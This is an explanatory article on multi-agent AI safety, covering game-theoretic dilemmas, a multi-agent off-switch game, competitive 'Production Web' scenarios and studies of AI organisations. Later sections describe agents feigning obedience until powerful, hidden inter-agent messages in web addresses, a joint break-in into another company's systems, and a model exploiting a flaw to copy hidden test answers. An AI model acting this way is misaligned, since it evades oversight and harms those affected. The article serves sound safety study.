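# Safety of multi-agent AI systems: dangers that arise between agents, and ways to shape their incentives

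## Agents, incentives and the single-agent picture of safety

Multi-agent safety is the branch of AI safety concerned with harm that comes from the interaction of several AI systems rather than from a fault in any one of them. Two driverless cars may each drive well and still collide because one keeps to the left and the other to the right. Pricing programs may each do the job their owners bought them for and together keep petrol prices high across a whole town. The field is young and draws on game theory and economics as much as on machine learning. Most safety research still concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in their survey of the field, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

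### Agents and where their behaviour comes from

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over time to pursue a goal or reward. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action from what it has observed so far. In current systems, that rule is usually a trained neural network.

Reward is a number that scores what the agent did, such as a point for winning a game or for writing code that passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring procedure assigns the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. Developers repeat this many times. They choose the reward but don't write the policy directly; it results from these adjustments. So they cannot simply look up what the agent will do in a situation that never came up in training.

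Most agents now in commercial use are built around a large language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines these agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads a task and writes a request to a tool, such as a web search or a command to run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until the task is done.

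Starting another agent can be one of those tools. In the version that OpenAI offers to software developers, a root agent can create a subagent and assign it a task, send it messages, give it more work, wait for its results, interrupt it, or list all running agents. Subagents use the same model and tools as the root and can start their own subagents, forming a tree. One reason to use subagents is speed, and another is that a model can take in only so much text at once, generally about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, notes that results are often better below 200,000. A subagent can read a long document and return only a paragraph. OpenAI's guide recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, or when several agents would compete for the same resource.

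### One system, one goal, one overseer

The usual picture of AI safety has one agent and one principal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, divided the principal's side of the relationship into three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the first two fail, for example by shutting down, repairing or dismantling the system.

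Two questions dominate research within this picture. One is whether the agent has the right goal. It often turns out that it doesn't quite, because the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer had in mind. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats some well-known cases: a program that had to sort a list returned an empty one, which counts as sorted, and another deleted the file that held the target output. The other question is whether the agent is corrigible, that is, willing to let people correct, stop or switch it off. (The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of that choice, has exactly two players, one human and one machine.)

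The single-agent picture is a sensible place to start, because getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard, and a method that fails with one agent is unlikely to work with a thousand. But it treats everything outside the agent as fixed. In a 2026 conference talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argued that this is wrong even for a chatbot with a single user, because safety training assumes that the user stays the same, while real users adapt to what the model does. When an agent's environment includes other agents that adapt, the result of its actions depends on what they choose, so a good goal and an off switch may not be enough to ensure a good outcome.

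### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest example has two agents, each with two possible actions. Agents A and B work for different companies and rely on the same online service, which slows down under load. Each agent can cooperate by sending requests sparingly or defect by flooding the service to get ahead in the queue. The numbers are the benefits to each agent's principal, with A's listed first.

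| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

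Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to cooperating while the other kept defecting would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. Overfishing and traffic jams are social dilemmas with more players.

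A can satisfy both requirements of the single-agent picture. Its goal is right, since it pursues only its principal's benefit, and it can be fully corrigible. Its principal could order it to cooperate, but if B defects, the principal would lose its last remaining point. B's principal is in the same position. Neither can repair the outcome by improving its own agent, and an inspector who examined the agents one at a time would find no fault in either.

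Agents that expect to meet again can have a selfish reason to cooperate, provided that each can see what the other did. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ), to each agent. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much whenever δ is ½ or more. But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the calculation doesn't show that agents will reach the better of the two. Letting them talk doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which copies of the company's models could talk while they played. The agents all settled on the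 same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's total.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is failure to work together despite shared goals. For example, driving on the left or the right is safe if everyone does the same, but dangerous if drivers follow different conventions. Researchers tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the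 researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the result doesn't estimate how often such failures happen on real roads, but it does show that two agents can block an ambulance even when each does what it was trained to do.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose goals differ but overlap, in which some agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the table above qualifies, since both agents would prefer a payoff of 3. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One assistant doing this is a nuisance, but if everyone had one, nobody could book a table.

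Collusion is cooperation that the principals or society do not want. The standard example is petrol pricing. Software at two neighbouring stations may learn that undercutting the rival only starts a price war, and so keep both prices high, although no one instructed it to. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price high is cooperation and cutting it is defection. But motorists, who are not players in the game, would much prefer that both stations defect. Whether cooperation between agents is a success or a failure therefore depends on how it affects others. This matters for AI safety because several proposals for controlling powerful AI have one system check another and rely on the two not cooperating.

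More capable models will probably not solve all three problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

They list seven risk factors that underlie these failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad traits), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (new openings for attack). They don't claim that the list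 is complete or that the factors are separate. The list deliberately leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system, and nearly all the benefits of having many systems.

### Where the question came from

Economists and computer scientists studied interacting agents long before anyone worried about advanced AI, but the topic became a question for AI safety in the late 2010s. In a 2018 preprint, published in a journal the following year, Manheim took the known ways a single system can go wrong by pursuing a flawed measure of its goal and examined what happens when several systems do so at once. Manheim named five failures: accidental steering, failed coordination, misalignment that an adversary exploits, faked or filtered inputs, and the hacking or takeover of another agent's goal.

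Accidental steering is the clearest example. Suppose a measure tracks the real goal up to 10, and any increase past 10 does harm. If four agents each raise it by 3, together they reach 12, though any three of them would have been harmless. None of the four needs to be malicious or badly designed by the usual tests. Manheim thought multi-agent failures like this were already happening, largely unnoticed, but granted that a single dominant AI was the more important threat to human survival.

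Critch and Krueger classified situations by how many people delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to, and observed that safety research had dealt mainly with one person and one system. They doubted that this arrangement would last. Once somebody can direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its makers may disagree about how to use it, sellers will profit from copies, and rivals will build their own. They call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

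Critch and Krueger argued that technical preparation for a world with many AI systems is wise whichever of two precedents holds, and that it has to come before the world is unstable enough to need it. They declined to predict which would hold. The hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the gases that destroy the ozone layer, which countries signed within 14 years of the discovery of the damage. People may likewise learn to manage the use of many AI systems once they have them. The gloomier precedent is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which the trading algorithms of competing firms produced a collapse that none of the firms had planned.

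In the same year, Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) shifted the question from deployment to training. Ngo argued that agents learning among other agents may pick up motives that nobody rewarded directly. The argument is part of a series, *Shaping safer goals*, which Ngo labelled speculative brainstorming.

### How many agents run together

Groups of advanced agents are no longer rare, though Hammond and colleagues could still call them that in early 2025. By August, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed products from several companies that start multiple copies of a model for one request. Kimi, a Chinese AI service, advertises up to 100 subagents working in parallel. OpenAI's tool for developers runs three subagents at a time by default. It has no fixed limit on how far developers can raise that number, on the total number of subagents created, or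 on how many levels deep subagents can create their own subagents.

The largest groups on record worked on mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI assigned agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A smaller group of nearly 100 had already settled a related problem in about 50 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

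Two months later, a team at Anthropic ran 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that the group finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort with dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days, but the 1,000 agents had a head start because the team gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

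All these agents worked for one principal towards one goal. This is the easiest case for a group, and the main worry is miscoordination. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy", by which its researchers meant groups of long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear chain of command. They found that agents still struggle in such groups. Even in the easiest case, a single overseer would have trouble keeping up. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages, and a person reading one every second, day and night, would need a month to finish. In the Fermat run, Martin and colleagues left routine checking to software. One program screened every shell command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed each action afterwards.

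## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Checking agents one at a time protects a group only if safety carries over from the members to the whole. Some properties do carry over. If none of ten people has a gun, the group is unarmed. But ten people who can each leave a room in two seconds may jam the doorway if they all leave at once. A simple mathematical model shows how corrigibility can also fail to carry over, so that people may be unable to stop a group even if they can stop every agent in it.

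### One agent and an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 as a model of corrigibility, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends it to several agents. In the original game, one agent has one possible action. It can act at once, wait for a human to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. If the action happens, the human and the agent each receive u, which may be negative. Otherwise, both get 0. The human knows u, but the agent doesn't.

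Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because the human will approve a good action and block a bad one. So an agent that is unsure what people want has its own reason to leave the decision to them. If the human chooses correctly only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting at once. But if the human chooses at random, waiting is worth only 1, and the agent does better by acting.

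Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly where the agent stops waiting when its belief about u follows a normal distribution, N(μ, σ²). Here μ is the agent's best guess and σ is its uncertainty. The human approves the action with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where β measures human irrationality. When β is close to 0, the human almost always chooses correctly, and when β is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. The agent waits if and only if

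|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

When μ = 1 and β = 1, a σ of 2 gives a limit of 2, so the agent waits. If σ = 1, the limit is ½, so it acts without asking. If σ = 1 but μ is −1 instead, it switches itself off without asking, which also counts as a failure of corrigibility in this model.

The limit comes from comparing waiting with acting. The two differ only when the human blocks the action, which happens with probability 1/(e^(u/β) + 1). Blocking makes the agent lose u if the action was good and prevents a loss if it was bad, so the average net loss from waiting is the average of u/(e^(u/β) + 1) over the agent's belief. This fraction equals e^(−u/2β) times u/(e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying a normal curve by e^(−u/2β) moves its centre from μ to μ − σ²/2β and leaves its width unchanged. The remaining factor takes opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero when the new centre is zero, which happens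 at μ = σ²/2β. If μ is larger, the agent loses more by waiting than it saves. A symmetrical argument covers negative μ.

Halving the agent's uncertainty cuts the limit to a quarter. If an agent keeps learning what people want while people keep making mistakes at the same rate, it will usually reach a point where it stops asking.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

An early version of the paper gives the example of two countries that each have an AI system to watch for cyberattacks. Both systems, A and B, detect signs of a weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each can respond immediately with a powerful but risky measure, wait for its own government's approval, or switch off. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

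| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, their governments can coordinate a response, which is worth 6 to each. If one agent acts while the other waits, it protects its own country and leaves the other country behind. If both act, their responses interfere with each other.

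When B is off, A gets 5 by waiting, 4 by acting and 0 by switching off, so it waits. B would do the same with A off, so each agent is corrigible on its own. If B waits, A still does best by waiting, with 6 against 4. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria (ones in which no agent picks its action at random). Both agents wait and get 6 each in one, and both act and get 3 each in the other.

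Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if it meets two conditions. Everyone waiting must be an equilibrium, and in every pure equilibrium, each agent must do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. A group fails if even one pure equilibrium violates the second condition, however unlikely the agents are to end up in it.

In this example the bad equilibrium isn't the obvious outcome. If A thinks that B will act with probability p and otherwise wait, A's expected payoff is 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p, from acting and 2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 4p, from waiting. Acting is better only when p is above 2/3. If p were 1/2, A would wait, expecting 4 instead of 3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent defects whatever it expects the other to do. The two countries in this example can avoid the bad outcome without any change in payoffs if each has good reason to believe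 that the other will wait.

The payoffs are also an assumption. Agrawal and colleagues offer the example to build intuition and note that it isn't a direct case of their theory. Changing a single payoff can change the conclusion. If a country that waits while the other acts gets 0 instead of 2, acting is the better choice whenever p is above 2/5, so an agent that thinks the odds are even will act. If the waiting country gets 3.5, perhaps because a treaty compensates it, waiting is always best and the bad equilibrium disappears. The danger therefore depends largely on how much a country loses by moving second, which is a fact about the world that can't be derived from the model.

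### Which groups stay corrigible

In the theory, all the agents have the same human overseer and receive the same real payoff, but they may have different beliefs. Let u₁ be the value of A's action if only A acts, and u₂ the value of B's action if only B acts. Agrawal and colleagues proved that when both actions together are worth u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible if and only if each member is. This holds for essentially any beliefs and any number of agents. B adds the same amount to the total whether A acts, waits or switches off, so B's contribution doesn't affect which option A prefers.

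But the value of one action often depends on whether the other happens. The paper's May 2026 version replaces the two countries with a firm that has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit for a single agent is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were off. When both are on, the only pure equilibrium is for both to launch without asking.

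If A waits and B launches, the manager may wrongly decide to run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. A can prevent this by launching its own campaign, and B reasons the same way about A. This failure depends on human error. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting would be at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agent did. The two countries have a different problem, because even a government that never makes a mistake cannot stop the other country's system from acting first.

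An agent will wait even when its partner acts if the amount its own action would add to the result passes the single-agent test. In the advertising example, A's campaign adds 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. By A's own beliefs, this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean is above the limit, so A launches. If A rated B's campaign as highly as its own, the mean would be 0 and A would wait. Even a small interaction between the actions can change the decision. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action alone and the limit is 0.5, so it would wait. If acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 and acts.

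Agrawal and colleagues describe such failures as "the norm" across the ways of combining payoffs that they tried, but they left most of the plots for a later version. The advertising example is fragile, because the agents' expectations of 0.48 are only just inside the limit and each agent keeps its view of both campaigns despite knowing that the other disagrees. Some of the failures are also fairly mild. In one set of plots, where each agent rates both actions equally, no agent acts without approval in any equilibrium. The groups that fail do so because an agent switches itself off without asking, or because no pure equilibrium exists. The model also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and cannot talk. Still, the proofs establish that testing each agent with the others switched off is not enough to show that the group is safe.

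### Competition between obedient systems

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition might lead to disaster over years, through many decisions that each seem reasonable. "Multipolar" means that more than one power has advanced AI.

The main story is about what Critch calls the Production Web. Several firms sell software that can manage a company. Companies that use it pull ahead, so their competitors must use it to keep up. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because they are the quickest to deal with. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap. Regulators can't keep pace, and lawsuits fail because competition law focuses on harm to consumers,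 who seem to be doing well. When people finally agree that the companies are not serving them, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They continue to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which would otherwise have stopped using them. The ending stays the same because competition always rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, but the group still arrives. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would be like distracting one of the walkers, which doesn't stop the group.

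A shorter story is closer to the two-country game. Each of two countries builds a system to detect attacks and sets it to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack, and the result is the same. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but Critch argues that the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause, and that improving either system would not remove it. Critch proposes building systems with strong preferences against harming humanity and also reducing the competitive pressure on whoever uses them.

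People already disagreed about whether such dangers would remain if each system behaved well. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo (2021) separated eight ideas that people tended to confuse. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Four concern training: that training agents together is a likely way to build AGI, that it is an especially dangerous way, that standard safety techniques would fail in such training, and that it makes new safety techniques possible. The other four concern deployment: that the first AGIs will enter a world full of AIs nearly as capable, that people will deploy AGIs in groups, that poor coordination among them is a major threat to human survival, and that conflict among them could cause large-scale suffering.

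Ngo thought all eight claims were worth investigating but doubted that all were true as stated. Ngo found the claim about coordination the weakest, seeing "little compelling explanation" of why many aligned AIs would be catastrophic together. Ngo was criticizing Critch's earlier argument from the 2010 flash crash, not the Production Web.

The Production Web is a much fuller explanation, but the systems in it may not be aligned. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training and turn out to conflict with human survival. Critch defended the example by describing a board of directors that tells its automated chief executive to check in less often, because the meetings slow the company down. The system obeys, and every board wishes the others would stop giving this instruction, but a board that stopped alone would leave its company slower than its rivals. Other safety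 researchers replied that a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. On that view, the story describes the familiar single-agent problem repeated in many companies.

Critics also doubted that competition is strong enough to force the outcome. Suppose companies on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people's welfare. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that company would still have about 69% of its original share. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Governments could also step in, and they should have plenty of warning if their own AI advisers are honest. Critch answered that the advantage of ignoring human values may be much larger during a fast transition,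 when each small concession makes the next one harder to refuse.

One reader of Ngo's post suggested that the several times human states have come close to nuclear war are a better precedent than the flash crash. AI systems that faithfully served those states might coordinate better, but they would also have more destructive technology. Another reader agreed that having many AIs matters but saw it as a governance problem, since technical research could still focus on making each system safe. Ngo partly disagreed, because someone may be confident that one AI isn't working against them and still be unsure about 1,000 copies working together.

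That last point is easier to accept in 2026 than in 2021, because OpenAI agents jointly broke into another company's systems in July. But it is hard to call those agents individually aligned, and pricing programs that jointly keep petrol expensive do limited harm. Ngo asked for a convincing route from aligned agents to catastrophe, and the best candidates are still stories and small games. Researchers can test the more modest question of whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team.

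### The same model alone and in an organisation

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. They gave each task to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. An organisation's members had different roles but a common goal, so none of them could gain by getting ahead of the others.

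Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them. In the other two tasks, a project manager and a team of programmers wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

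A panel of AI models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so a low ethics score mainly means that Claude departed from its developer's rules. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured the results.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals earned top marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People also rated 74 proposals without knowing which system wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42.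 The human raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, but their ratings confirmed that the gap did not come only from the AI graders.

In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities, who refinanced frequently and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed finding these customers by postcode and preparing paperwork to defend the policy against regulators. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

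Shen and colleagues traced the difference to two features of how the organisations worked. Managers split up the work, and an agent with a narrow job, such as a financial forecast, tended to ignore any concern that its instructions left out. Agents with broader roles raised ethical objections, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers approved work too easily. One agent proposed testing the news program in a way that would favour false stories. Its reviewer had written a more balanced method itself, yet approved the proposal without comment.

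In another news team, one agent wrote instructions to minimise misinformation, while a different agent wrote code that ranked false articles first. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. This looks more like a bug than a decision to put profit before truth, and Shen and colleagues accept that some alignment failures in organisations are really failures of competence.

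The researchers tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with and without a hierarchy, and found that structure had only a small effect on ethics. They also say that simply adding reviews doesn't close the gap, but they give no results for that experiment.

The choice of model mattered much more. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and organisations of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly. With Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4.1 but also old by now, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false stories both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed at 0.14.

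## How training among other agents shapes what they want

Shen and colleagues found that the choice of model affected a team's ethics far more than the team's structure did. A group's behavior therefore depends heavily on how its members were trained. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo asked what agents would come to want if they were trained among other agents.

### Opponents as teachers

Ngo's starting point was that developers who want to build an AGI need a curriculum, a series of training tasks that teaches general skills, and that designing one may be very hard. In 2020, some programs excelled at Go or StarCraft, but none had very general abilities. Self-play is one way to avoid writing the curriculum by hand. A Go program that plays against copies of itself always meets an opponent of its own strength, so the task gets harder as the program improves.

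Leibo, Hughes, Lanctot and Graepel extended this idea to larger groups and richer worlds in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). An autocurriculum is a sequence of ever harder challenges that agents create for one another as they learn. When one agent finds a better strategy, the others must adapt, and their solutions give the first agent a new problem.

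*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes the best-known demonstration, a game of hide-and-seek. Two teams of simulated agents played in an arena with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. Neither team got points for moving objects.

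These strategies developed over hundreds of millions of games. At first the seekers chased the hiders. Then the hiders learned to shut themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the walls. The hiders began locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. The seekers then found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not foreseen, and the hiders responded by locking every box in place beforehand.

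The scoring stayed the same throughout, but the hiders learned to build because the seekers chased them, and the seekers then learned to climb in response. So agents can teach one another skills that nobody rewards directly, as Ngo's argument requires. But when Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tests of counting, memory and building, the hide-and-seek training helped with only three, and by modest amounts. They also didn't examine what the agents wanted outside the game, which is what matters for safety.

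### Motives nobody chose

Ngo imagined rewarding a group of agents for gathering food in a rich virtual world. To get more of it, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Researchers would care about those skills rather than the food, but a skill like coalition-building is hard to recognise and reward directly. Ngo therefore expected developers to choose an unimportant reward that encourages competition and cooperation. Most of the pressure on the agents would then come from one another.

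An agent that seeks resources and allies tends to do better in almost any world that contains other agents, whether the game is about food or territory. If training reinforces resource-gathering often enough, the agent may come to want resources for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources as a means to it. Ngo is describing an earlier stage, when training gives the agent its goals.

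Ngo expected AGI to develop in a similar way to human intelligence, with a long first phase that builds general abilities and a short second phase, called fine-tuning, that teaches useful work. Over a very long time, humans evolved abstract thought, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, along with some drives that are hard to change. They didn't evolve to do accounting, but they can learn it in a few years.

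A short second phase gives people less training to supervise, which seems good for safety, but it may leave the drives from the first phase in place. Suppose developers fine-tune a resource-hungry agent to run a company and penalise it for taking resources for itself. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time.

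The argument depends on how hard it is to remove an ingrained goal, which Ngo supported with an analogy rather than an experiment. The analogy is imperfect because evolution can change a brain only indirectly, through genes, while a training algorithm adjusts the network itself. Fine-tuning might therefore change motives that schooling can't. But the algorithm adjusts the network only in response to behaviour, so it won't correct the motives of an agent that pretends well.

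### Training agents to obey

The problem is hard to fix by penalising bad behaviour during the first phase too, because it isn't clear what counts as bad behaviour in a simulated world. Hoarding virtual food, for example, hurts nobody and may be how an agent learns to plan. Ngo proposed training the agents' motives instead. People, or figures representing them, would give orders inside the virtual world, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying.

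The orders should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience reliably earns the reward. Some could even be ones that people would hate to see an agent follow in the real world. Ngo also wanted the orders to come very clearly from humans. Ngo suggested that evolution failed to give people a direct desire to spread their genes because the idea was too abstract for a brain to pick up easily.

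One reader of the post objected that agents would learn to follow orders literally rather than as intended. If software judges obedience to "jump" by time spent off the ground, the agents will leap off cliffs or climb trees. They might also obey only because disobedient agents die in the simulation, a reason that disappears outside it. Any agent could also exploit obedient neighbours by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The neighbours would then learn to distrust every order that didn't match the usual format exactly, possibly including a genuine order in the real world.

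Another reader used Ngo's own argument to object that if an agent already wants to survive and gather resources, obedience training will most easily teach it that obeying people helps it do both. Ngo shared this concern but hoped that timing would help, since lessons in obedience could begin when training was 20% complete, and work as a chief executive might begin at 99%. It would also be easier in a simulation than in an executive's job to give the agent orders that oppose its other motives.

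It isn't clear that either measure would be enough. A large reward gives an agent with almost any motive a reason to obey, so a high score wouldn't show which motive the agent had.

Ngo suggested two more remedies elsewhere in *Shaping safer goals*. One is to build environments that favour specialisation. If each agent is good at something different, they all gain by carrying out one another's requests, and the habit might extend to requests from people. The other is to begin with whatever training teaches skills fastest, then move to safer kinds before the agents can do serious harm. Developers would need to know when to switch, and motives from the early training might persist.

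### What developers did instead

Today's leading agents were not trained in virtual worlds full of rivals. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is typical. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first pretrained it on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to make it an assistant with the values in the company's constitution.

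During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. No other agent competes with it, and it gains nothing by holding resources. The model learns a great deal about rivalry and alliances from human writing, but learning about such motives isn't the same as having them. In 2020, Ngo remarked that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, came closest to the pattern of long general training followed by a little fine-tuning, but wasn't sure it made sense to speak of GPT-3's motivations. The forecast was right about the two phases, but so far the first has consisted of predicting text rather than training among other agents.

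Developers added other agents later, during reinforcement learning, when they began training models to work with subagents. This social training is much narrower than the kind Ngo had in mind, and the agents mostly share a goal, but it can still teach unintended habits.

### From an official channel to improvised ones

The most direct evidence comes from the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during security tests in July 2026. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with their subagents through an official collaboration tool. In August, OpenAI reported that some models had, in rare cases, learned during training to communicate by other means when the tool was switched off.

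Collaboration between agents often began when one agent left a note on a shared system, as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and used the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI gives a made-up but representative example in which an agent hides a message in a web address on a shared page, giving the answer to question 12 of a test and asking for the answer to question 19.

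OpenAI believes the habit began when the models learned from using the official tool that collaboration helped, and so looked for other ways to collaborate when the tool wasn't available. To measure the problem, the company reviewed the chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts) from one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July break-in. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

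The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI describes no comparison with a model that went through the same training without the collaboration tool, and its own review suggests another possible cause: the models were also learning to cheat in ways that involved no other agent. One model, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a flaw that let it reach the hidden program, copied the answer and earned the reward. Training may have taught the models to try any unintended resource, including another agent's notes.

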